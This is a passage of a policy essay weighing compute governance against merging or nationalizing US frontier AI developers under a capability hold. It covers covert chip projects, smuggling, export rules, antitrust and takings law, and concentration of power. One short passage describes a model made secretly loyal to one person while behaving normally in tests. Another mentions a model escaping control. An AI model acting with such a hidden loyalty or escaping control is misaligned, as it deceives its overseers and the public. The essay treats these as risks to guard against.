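A single project would also have staff and could have inspectors, but it would lack an outside peer and, if the state ran it, an overseer with no stake in the result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes some internal substitutes. A dedicated team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. Another division would plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

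These arrangements would help against a reckless team or a disloyal manager. They would do much less if the project's director or the president wanted to exceed the limit, perhaps because intelligence reports suggested that China was about to. The staff responsible for objecting would work for them. Employees who went to the press might be breaking secrecy laws, whereas employees of a private company can usually report a breach to a government that doesn't own the company. A breach by the merged project would also be larger, since Berg and Ho estimate that it would have 4 to 5 times as much compute as the biggest separate developer.

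A government could also collude with a licensed company by quietly asking it to exceed its limit. The other companies would have a strong reason to complain, and they might find out when the favoured company bought chips that its licence didn't allow it to use. So the overseer problem exists under both routes but is worse under consolidation. A merged project with inspectors from outside the government running it, for example from other countries, would keep most of the advantage of having only one developer to watch.

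### Projects on hidden chips

A covert project won't apply for a licence, so the authorities have to find its chips. The AI Futures Project, which has done the most detailed public work on this, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the US and China could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most of them are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that a country could declare.

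A reader commenting on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a post about the plan's open questions, quotes an estimate from the supplement on covert projects of how much compute China could hide. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the US side of the plan are carried out competently. China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the chips later.

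In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median is 0.75% of the total. The AI Futures Project says a covert project would have about one-thirtieth as much compute as the leading developers had before the deal.

A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have only a thirtieth of the legal stock of 2029, but more than the roughly 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, around 13 times the compute of the largest training run known in July 2025. The project could therefore build a model well beyond those of 2025.

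*Introducing Plan A* nevertheless reports that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that compute drives most progress, and hidden projects can pick up others' methods but not their chips. Plan A therefore lets legal developers progress mainly by adding chips, and tries to slow the discovery of better methods. The covert project would also struggle to use the best legal AIs for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them.

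The ten-year estimate is therefore very sensitive to how fast methods improve. If efficiency grew threefold a year, a project with a thirtieth of the compute could match the pre-deal leaders' effective compute in about three years. With tenfold growth, it would need a year and a half. Reaching superintelligence would take longer than matching the leaders, so the estimate could still be right, but it seems to depend on Plan A holding back algorithmic progress, which is the hardest part of the plan.

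The AI Futures Project's current best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project builds AI better than the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. It puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50%. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. One member also says that timing matters a great deal. Starting the deal a year before AI reaches the Automated Coder level looks very good to them, but they would worry much more about covert projects if it started at that level or later.

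The hidden project discussed here is run by a government, which is probably the right case to worry about. A private group would have to acquire hundreds of thousands of chips, power them and keep its staff quiet, all without a state's protection. Linking ordinary phones and computers isn't a realistic alternative yet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and that the largest training run so far to be spread over many sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

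A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a harder case, in which researchers find an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence and only the US and Chinese governments know about it. Each could then use it without the other noticing. Merging the American companies would not prevent this, and would give the US government more control over the people who knew the method.

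### When somebody has to act on the evidence

Proving that no covert project exists is harder than proving that one does, because finding a single illegal cluster is enough to prove a breach, while even a thousand clean inspections could have missed one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the asymmetric burden of proving negative claims among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement.

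Most alarms will be false. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, one of which is cheating, with a test that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. They should expect about ten false alarms, and any given alarm has only about an 8% chance of being real. Officials will get used to hearing innocent explanations, which will make it easier for a real violator to pass off a false one.

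Some critics of Plan A think its main weakness is that it depends on people to act on what the monitoring finds. The plan can produce excellent evidence, but someone still has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error and, if it isn't, take unpleasant action. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project itself imagines for the plan, the monitoring works, but regulators are too deferential to the companies or decision-makers approve a safety case because they want it to be true.

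Supporters of the plan usually reply that it relies on incentives rather than good character, since each government knows that cheating would invite retaliation. But the threat deters governments only if they expect someone to carry it out. Retaliation depends on officials agreeing about what the evidence means, possibly within weeks and possibly when an accusation would wreck a trade deal.

### The record of chip export controls

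The closest thing to a real test of enforcement is the US effort, over several years, to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Export controls are weaker than the controls a hold would use, but they show how well a government keeps track of chips when people can make a lot of money by hiding them.

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have supplied around 6% of China's capacity for running models, with a range of 1% to 30%. A government this uncertain about how many chips were smuggled would find it very hard to estimate the size of a hidden project.

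The estimates are so wide because almost all the evidence is indirect. CNAS extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI ran simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting, and made two estimates. One is of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other is based on how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and in what volumes. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold, so each estimate is a check on the other.

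Documented cases involve far fewer chips than these estimates. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At roughly $31,000 each, that would be around 430 chips, or 0.3% of CNAS's median for 2024 alone. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, bundled into larger contracts. C4ADS wasn't trying to count every smuggled chip, but the gap is so large that, if the estimates are anywhere near right, most smuggling has not been publicly documented.

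Simply counting chips can sometimes reveal more. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. ChinaTalk says the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. If the discrepancy is real, a mandatory register with regular inspections would have revealed it much sooner. This is the best reason to think that a hold could be enforced better than export controls have been.

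Export controls have also failed without smuggling. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled chip components before the controls took effect, and that TSMC helped make more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. Tencent installed legally bought chips in a facility that very likely broke a separate limit on supercomputers. Governments negotiating a hold in public should expect companies and states to stockpile as Huawei did, and the one-year head start in Plan A's estimate may be too short if negotiations take a long time.

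American policy hasn't consistently aimed to keep chips out of China. In January 2026 the government set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to Chinese firms. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities, as banks do, and the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese firms to buy just under a million H200s. It argues that the strictness of the written rules matters less than whether anyone can audit the chips once they are in China, where the US has little leverage.

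### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which until recently was mostly legal. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute. They make up a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than its domestic chips. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

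These data centres were not hard to find. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The US knew where the chips were and had a good idea who was using them, but it had no rule against this use.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before providing chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese, and the bureau will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless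 the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

The threshold of 760 H100s is low enough for frontier training, since a run of 10^27 FLOP on that many chips would take about a century at 40% utilization. It would be far too high to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size would take only 38 days. A developer could also try to rent just under 760 chips from each of many providers, and the rule would then work only if someone added up the contracts.

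ChinaTalk describes several gaps in the rule. It doesn't cover data centres in the US, so a Chinese company could apparently rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to fix this. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on a video or shopping app, needs no licence. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The analyst Chris McGuire says the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if the bureau reads it broadly. A chip used to rank videos can also train a model, so checking the exemption needs the same kind of audit as checking a company's compute allocation.

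The larger doubt is whether the bureau will enforce the rule. It will consider each application case by case and hasn't said what factors it will weigh. ChinaTalk reports that critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown on diverted chips. It also reports that, a week after the rule came out, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a still-unresolved scandal over diversion and espionage. The 90 days haven't passed, so nobody knows how the bureau will treat a provider that ignores the rule.

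In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If exemptions and leaks let half of the renting continue, the delay would be slightly over five months. The delay in Chinese AI capabilities would probably be shorter than the delay in compute.

The rule's other main provision ends a system that let chip factories certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's design was allowed. The Financial Times, as cited by ChinaTalk, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers. Those two companies have a great deal to lose and responded to the change within weeks, while the government still has to find and judge dozens of data centre operators and intermediaries. A hold should probably rely as much as possible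 on the few companies that make the chips.

### How long China would need to catch up

If the US alone adopted a hold, a Chinese developer that went past the limit wouldn't be violating anything. The important question would be how long the developer took to pass it.

The current gap of 6 to 7 months probably understates the American lead because it is based on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months, since American developers often keep their best models to themselves for a while and Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

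The larger estimate, an American lead of 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers had no American work to follow, builds on IFP's comparison of the two countries' compute. IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that they gain somewhat more from following, because a lab that waits can also buy training datasets and practice environments for a fraction of the original price, copy efficiency improvements that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

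Under a hold, the shorter estimates seem more relevant at first. American companies would keep selling models at the permitted level, so Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they caught up. At the recent pace, that might take seven to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, but for a complete American halt. After catching up, Chinese developers would have nobody to follow and much less compute to work with. *America First* makes a version of this argument for a unilateral slowdown. If Chinese progress depends as heavily on American models as people often say, China is unlikely to race ahead once those models stop improving.

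American companies could lengthen the period by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But these measures protect programming less well than mathematics. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can see every step, and anyone can check whether the code works. Chinese developers also seem to have copied programming more than any other ability. One campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba targeted software engineering and involved 151 million exchanges. A hold set at the Automated Coder would freeze American models at a level defined by programming, the ability that is easiest to copy.

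An analyst interviewed in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* doubts that the US can fully stop distillation. The analyst would instead cut off Chinese developers' access to American compute, so that they couldn't do the rest of the training or serve the resulting models to many customers. Anthropic argues that blocking both distillation and compute access could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, and past export controls give reason to doubt that the government would carry them out that thoroughly. But even a 12-month lead would let a domestic hold last several months longer than the present gap allows.

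China could also pool its own chips, and an American hold would give it more time and more reason to do so. An older AI Futures Project article, *Why America Wins*, points out that the relevant measure is one project's compute, not a whole country's. It gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, and in its scenario China put two thirds of its national stock into a single project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Two thirds of that would be about 1.9 million, more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

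Merging the American AI companies and pooling their resources before the hold began might add up to a year to the American lead, but it wouldn't by itself slow China down. Harris and Harris pair their national project with espionage and counterintelligence, but the agencies responsible can do that work, and officials can enforce export controls, whether or not the companies merge.

If China agreed to a hold, consolidation might make its compliance harder to check. China would want to inspect American sites in return for opening its own. Private data centres can admit foreign inspectors under supervision. But a commenter on the AI Frontiers proposal objects that classified sites would be closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. A national project is much more likely to be classified than a licensed company. If the US kept its single project secret,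 it would struggle to demand that China open every large data centre.

### How much of the problem a merger removes

The AI Futures Project estimates that, under Plan A, there is a 10% chance that a covert project succeeds undetected before 2040 and a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down. As a rough illustration, if these risks are independent of each other and of what companies do, the chance of at least one of these failures would be 55% even if no licensed company ever cheated.

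If each company has a 5% chance of an undetected breach over the whole period, including the companies brings the total risk to 65% with five companies and 57% with one. If the 5% applies every year for ten years, the totals are 97% and 73%. So a merger helps most when inspections are poor, and good inspections would achieve much of the same improvement without a merger.

That comparison is generous to the merger because it assumes that the project's overseer wants the hold to last. If so, consolidation is the better way to deal with cheating by companies. The 55% would stay roughly the same, but would rise if a secret national project made the other government less willing to keep the agreement.

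## What each route demands of companies, customers and the law

A government that wants one frontier developer has to buy the existing companies, seize them or persuade their owners to combine. If it regulates them through compute instead, the owners keep their companies but have to let outsiders see much of what happens inside them. The US government currently lacks the legal power to do most of what either approach requires.

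### What outsiders would see

To enforce a hold on separate companies, the authorities might need access to any of these:

- **Chip locations.** A register shows where each chip is and when it moves.
- **Data centres.** Inspectors visit, install cameras, and measure power use and network traffic.
- **Workload logs.** Each entry shows who ran a job, on which chips and when.
- **Code and data.** Auditors read the code and datasets behind a research job.
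- **Internal model use.** Auditors see what employees asked a model to do and which experiments it then started.
- **People.** Inspectors interview researchers, and whistleblowers can contact the inspectors.

Enforcing a limit on large training runs requires the register, the site visits, and enough of the logs and code to confirm what each run is doing. A cap on capabilities R&D is much more intrusive, because an auditor can't classify a small experiment without learning what it is for.

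Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Those supervisors also have broad access to internal data, processes and staff, so Americans already accept this much access in one industry. But an evaluator who reads a frontier developer's training code might learn something that would let a rival halve its largest expense, and bank supervisors seldom learn anything so useful to a competitor.

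### Customers who were promised privacy

In an interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that AI research should be transparent but people's conversations with ChatGPT should stay private. To apply that rule, an auditor has to know which conversations belong to customers.

Some customers with confidential material, such as hospitals or law firms, buy AI services on condition that the developer keeps no record of what they send or receive. Larsen and Dean would respect these zero-data-retention agreements. The log would still list the account, the model and the number of tokens, but it would contain no transcript. Without one, the auditor couldn't confirm that the work was for a customer, so a developer could disguise research by running it through a friendly company's zero-retention account.

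In Larsen and Dean's example of a company under a cap, about half of all compute serves customers. If a fifth of that runs under zero-retention agreements, a company with one million H100-equivalents would use about 100,000 of them for work that no auditor can read. If a tenth of that work were disguised research, the company would be hiding about 1% of its total compute. That would matter little under a 15% cap, but more under a rule that forbids capabilities R&D altogether.

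The auditor could start by checking who the largest zero-retention customers are and whether they pay normal prices, which would catch crude evasion without anyone reading a conversation. Software could also label each conversation before deleting it and keep only the label, though customers would have to trust the software. The strictest option would be to count all unreadable work as capabilities R&D, which would give companies a strong reason to stop offering zero-retention agreements. Customers with the most sensitive data would lose most. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building auditing tools that preserve privacy, which suggests that adequate ones don't exist yet.

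Consolidation wouldn't remove the privacy problem. If a nationalized developer still served the public, a state-owned body would hold customers' conversations, and many foreign customers would probably leave.

### Secrets that pass through auditors

An auditor who inspects three companies learns the best methods of all three. If a company plans to spend $10 billion on training, a rival's method that halves the compute needed could save it $5 billion. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

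A regulator could give each company a separate audit team and bar auditors from working for a competitor for several years. The MIRI draft already keeps code and data at the developer's site. These precautions are sensible but have drawbacks. For example, separate teams would be less likely to notice that two companies were hiding research in the same way.

US law could also limit what foreign inspectors see. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US limits companies' sharing of defence technology with foreign nationals. If officials applied similar restrictions to frontier AI, an American company would need the government's permission before showing training code to a Chinese inspector.

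Plan A demands the most, since companies would have to publish their algorithms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. It owed nothing for data that the company had submitted knowing the agency might disclose it. A law that made publication a condition of future training would therefore probably cost the government less than one that exposed secrets companies already have.

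### More people under supervision as the threshold falls

Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Perhaps a dozen American companies would qualify. A hold with a low compute threshold would affect far more organizations.

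The table shows roughly how many H100s could complete a run of each size in 100 days at 40% utilization. The last column is a guess based on who could afford the chips at the 2025 price of $31,000 each.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Who would come under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $9 billion | A few frontier developers |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | Other large technology companies |
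| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million | Well-funded startups and national laboratories |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million | Universities and small firms |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | A single research group |

Small organizations would also find supervision harder to afford. If compliance cost $1 million a year, it would equal about 0.01% of the price of the largest cluster in the table but 11% of the price of the 290-chip cluster. A regulator could pay for the inspections or let universities use a shared, supervised facility.

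The rule would also cover more organizations as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, matching the largest run in the table would take about $37 million worth of chips instead of $9 billion. A hold that at first required supervising five companies could eventually require supervising hundreds of organizations. Merging the five companies wouldn't prevent this, because a single project also needs limits on everyone else.

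Bans on research affect people who own no chips. Scher and colleagues describe their proposed restrictions as narrow, but inspectors would enforce them partly by interviewing researchers. In the US, a ban on publishing certain algorithms would probably also face a First Amendment challenge.

### What changes hands in a consolidation

Under full nationalization, the state would own the models, chips and contracts, and officials would choose the research. They would probably classify much of it, so researchers who now publish some of their safety work might have to stop publishing it. Staff might need security clearances, which many foreign researchers would struggle to get. The government also could not keep people who wanted to leave, and a developer that lost its best researchers would be worth much less than the government had paid for it.

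Frontier developers can have complicated ownership. Anthropic's seven founders together hold only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC were among the investors in a private sale alongside its November stock market listing. Nationalizing Anthropic would therefore mean buying out a competitor and several suppliers, including TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry whose cooperation a hold would need.

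Consolidation can take less than this from investors. In one version of Bostrom's model, a publicly traded company buys its rivals, the government waives antitrust enforcement, and foreign investors can keep or buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The government could also grant only one licence to develop AGI. The rivals' shareholders would be better off than if the government seized their companies outright, though a company about to lose its licence would have little bargaining power over the price.

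The US can already restrict foreign investors without nationalizing anything. Bostrom notes that a federal committee reviews foreign investment and can block a stake, cap it, or limit the investor's votes and access to information.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies that want to slow down together before a law requires it have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, usually including those to limit output, are illegal per se, so the companies can't defend them by giving a good reason.

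A coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds that the risk depends on the design. He considers a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme could take three forms:

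- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
- Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts its rivals' output.
- The companies sign a formal agreement to pause. A court might well treat this as illegal per se.

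Firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a good enough defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

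Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down. They could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. That would be a better legal position, but it would make a fixed capability limit harder to write into the agreement.

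The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. A joint safety laboratory could qualify. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, as a hold would have to.

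The antitrust agencies could also issue guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but that doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a letter in which the department says whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Such a letter wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

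As Felstead points out, most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required every developer to stop at a stated level, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to make a hold mandatory, but not to merge the companies.

### Powers the government has, and powers it would need

Export control is the strongest power already in use. In November, besides the new rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department restricted sales to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But export controls mainly cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they do little to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

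The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies, and Bostrom says the government can also use it to make them disclose their capabilities. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to require reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, under an order that President Trump revoked in 2025. A president might use the Act again for a chip register or regular disclosures, if Congress keeps renewing the Act's powers. A general ban on large training runs would be much harder to justify under a law for securing supplies.

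States have acted sooner than Congress, as Tam describes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could provide some of the information a hold needs, but none of the duties Tam describes limits how capable a model can be.

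A binding national hold would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several relevant bills:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
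- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

The last of these comes closest to a hold. The other two give officials emergency powers, whereas a hold should stop development before there is an emergency. Anthropic's draft is narrower still. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

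Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. The Trump administration has so far favoured voluntary safeguards, so a hold before 2029 would probably need either the president's support or a much larger bipartisan majority than any of these bills has yet attracted.

### Merging or seizing the companies

A private merger would fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Combining all the leading developers would be about as clear a violation as possible. The federal agencies could decline to object, but a state or a competitor could still sue. To be safe from such suits, the merger would need an exemption from Congress too.

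If the government takes a company, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, usually fair market value. Ordinary regulation costs taxpayers much less, because a rule that lowers a company's value without taking its property usually requires no compensation, although courts consider severe cases individually. If a hold cut a $1.5 trillion company's value by a third, its shareholders would normally bear the $500 billion loss, but taxpayers would bear it if the government had already bought the company at full price.

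A president can't bypass Congress just by ordering a seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to seize them. Justice Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman had argued that the army needed the steel, so a national security argument for seizing an AI company might also fail.

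The federal government can seize companies when Congress has approved it. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and Congress then set the owners' compensation according to their recent earnings. A similar law could let the government take temporary control of AI developers without buying them.

### Cost, time and what can be undone

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its value that day ranged from $1.5 trillion at the offer price to about $2 trillion soon after trading opened. Clubic put OpenAI's value at $1 trillion or more when the company filed to list its shares. SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, was worth about $1.95 trillion, but much of that value comes from its rocket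 and satellite businesses. Google DeepMind has no separate market price.

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost the government at least $2.75 trillion, about 275 times the upper estimate for Plan A's initial monitoring equipment. The government would get valuable assets for its money, but it would also inherit the companies' obligations. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing. A merger could avoid the cash payment if shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the new company.

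The table compares the main options. The times leave out how long Congress or a foreign government would take to agree.

| Option | Main cost | Time to set up | What would be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited disclosure | Auditors and logging software | Companies could begin now | Auditors' knowledge of company secrets |
| Register and monitoring equipment | Under $10 billion for the first equipment | 120 days for MIRI's register, 1–2 years for Plan A's equipment | Little, apart from published algorithms |
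| New limits built into chips | More than $800 billion to replace 27 million H100s at 2025 prices | 5.5 to 8 years for wide use | Scrapped chips and fixed-purpose replacements |
| Merger by exchanging shares | Legal work and disruption | Months or more | Combined teams, code and contracts |
| Nationalization | At least $2.75 trillion for two companies | Days to take control, much longer to integrate | Lost staff and investors' trust |

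Monitoring is much cheaper than buying the companies, but replacing the country's AI chips could cost about as much as buying a large frontier developer. Compute governance is therefore the cheap option only if it uses inspectors and monitoring equipment with existing chips.

Most inspections could stop as soon as a hold ended. A licence could lapse, the cameras could come down, and customers could get their old privacy terms back. But auditors would still know what they had read, and competitors would keep any algorithm that Plan A had made public.

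Data centres built during a hold would also remain after it ended. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed, developers would race with ten or even a hundred times more compute than they had at the start. He therefore wants governments to destroy the data centres built after the agreement. That would roughly restore the original balance between the countries, but at enormous cost, and each government would have to trust the other to do the same.

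Consolidation is harder to reverse than compute governance. Model weights are easy to copy, so every company that emerged from a break-up could start with the same model. Dividing the researchers, chips and customers would be much harder, and investors who had lost their shares might demand a higher return before buying again. The U.S. government returned the railroads in 1920, a little over two years after taking control, but the owners had kept their shares throughout and each company's tracks were still in place.

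## Who gains power under each route, and by whose consent

Running the railroads gave the U.S. government little new power over Congress, the courts or the voters, but running the country's only frontier AI project could give it much more. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which might make a coup easier. A regulator that decided who could use advanced chips would also have unusual power.

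An arrangement can be lawful and still give people good reason to reject it. Three questions help to judge whether a hold is legitimate:

- Who consented to it?
- Who can object to a decision or appeal against it, and would that change anything?
- Does the rule bind everyone alike, including the government that enforces it?

### What disappears with the last competitor

Forethought is very unsure whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad, but leans against it because a single project would have far more power than any one of several projects. The single project would have most of the country's AI chips and many of its best researchers, and no other Western organization would have comparable models.

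A single project could also make wrongdoing harder to discover. Someone with enough access might make a model secretly loyal to one person, while it still behaved normally in tests. Experts at a rival company could look for signs of this and might win customers by exposing it. After a merger, few people outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to look.

Competition also gives the public access to advanced AI, because a company that keeps its best model to itself can lose customers to one that doesn't. A monopoly could sell weaker models and use the best ones internally. Forethought thinks this would seriously disempower everyone else once AI could do much more than today's chatbots.

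A single project would probably be closer to the president. Any frontier developer is likely to work with the government, but a president has limited time and could direct one project much more closely than five companies. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would each become less able to resist the other.

A hold would reduce some of this danger, since the project couldn't build anything above the permitted level. The greatest risk might come when the hold ended. Whoever decided to resume would control the only organization ready to do so, and could move well ahead before anyone else had a comparable model.

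The additional danger of merging depends on how many developers there would otherwise be. Merging five strong competitors would remove more independent power than merging two, especially if those two already worked closely with the same officials.

### Checks that a government can withdraw

Supporters of a single project can reply that good design would limit its power. Many companies could adapt and sell its models. The law could require the project to publish what its models can do and what risks they pose, and could forbid it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

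Forethought accepts that a merged or nationalized project, if subject to checks, might concentrate power only a little. But these checks would be policies, so a government could reverse them more easily than it could end competition between companies. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that comes close to solving this problem, and asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

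A government could remove the limits on a chip regulator, just as it could remove the checks on a national project. If it removed the checks on a national project, it would already control the models, the chips and the staff. With an unrestricted regulator, it would have a chip register and a team of inspectors, but it would still need companies to build and run the models it wanted.

Checks would be harder to withdraw if other countries controlled them. Bostrom suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each. Data centres would run only while enough of those countries sent signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries, but no fewer, could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors if the US tries to seize an AI company. The same mechanism could help enforce a hold, but it would also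 cut off customers, and the country hosting the data centres might find a way to remove it.

### Answering to voters

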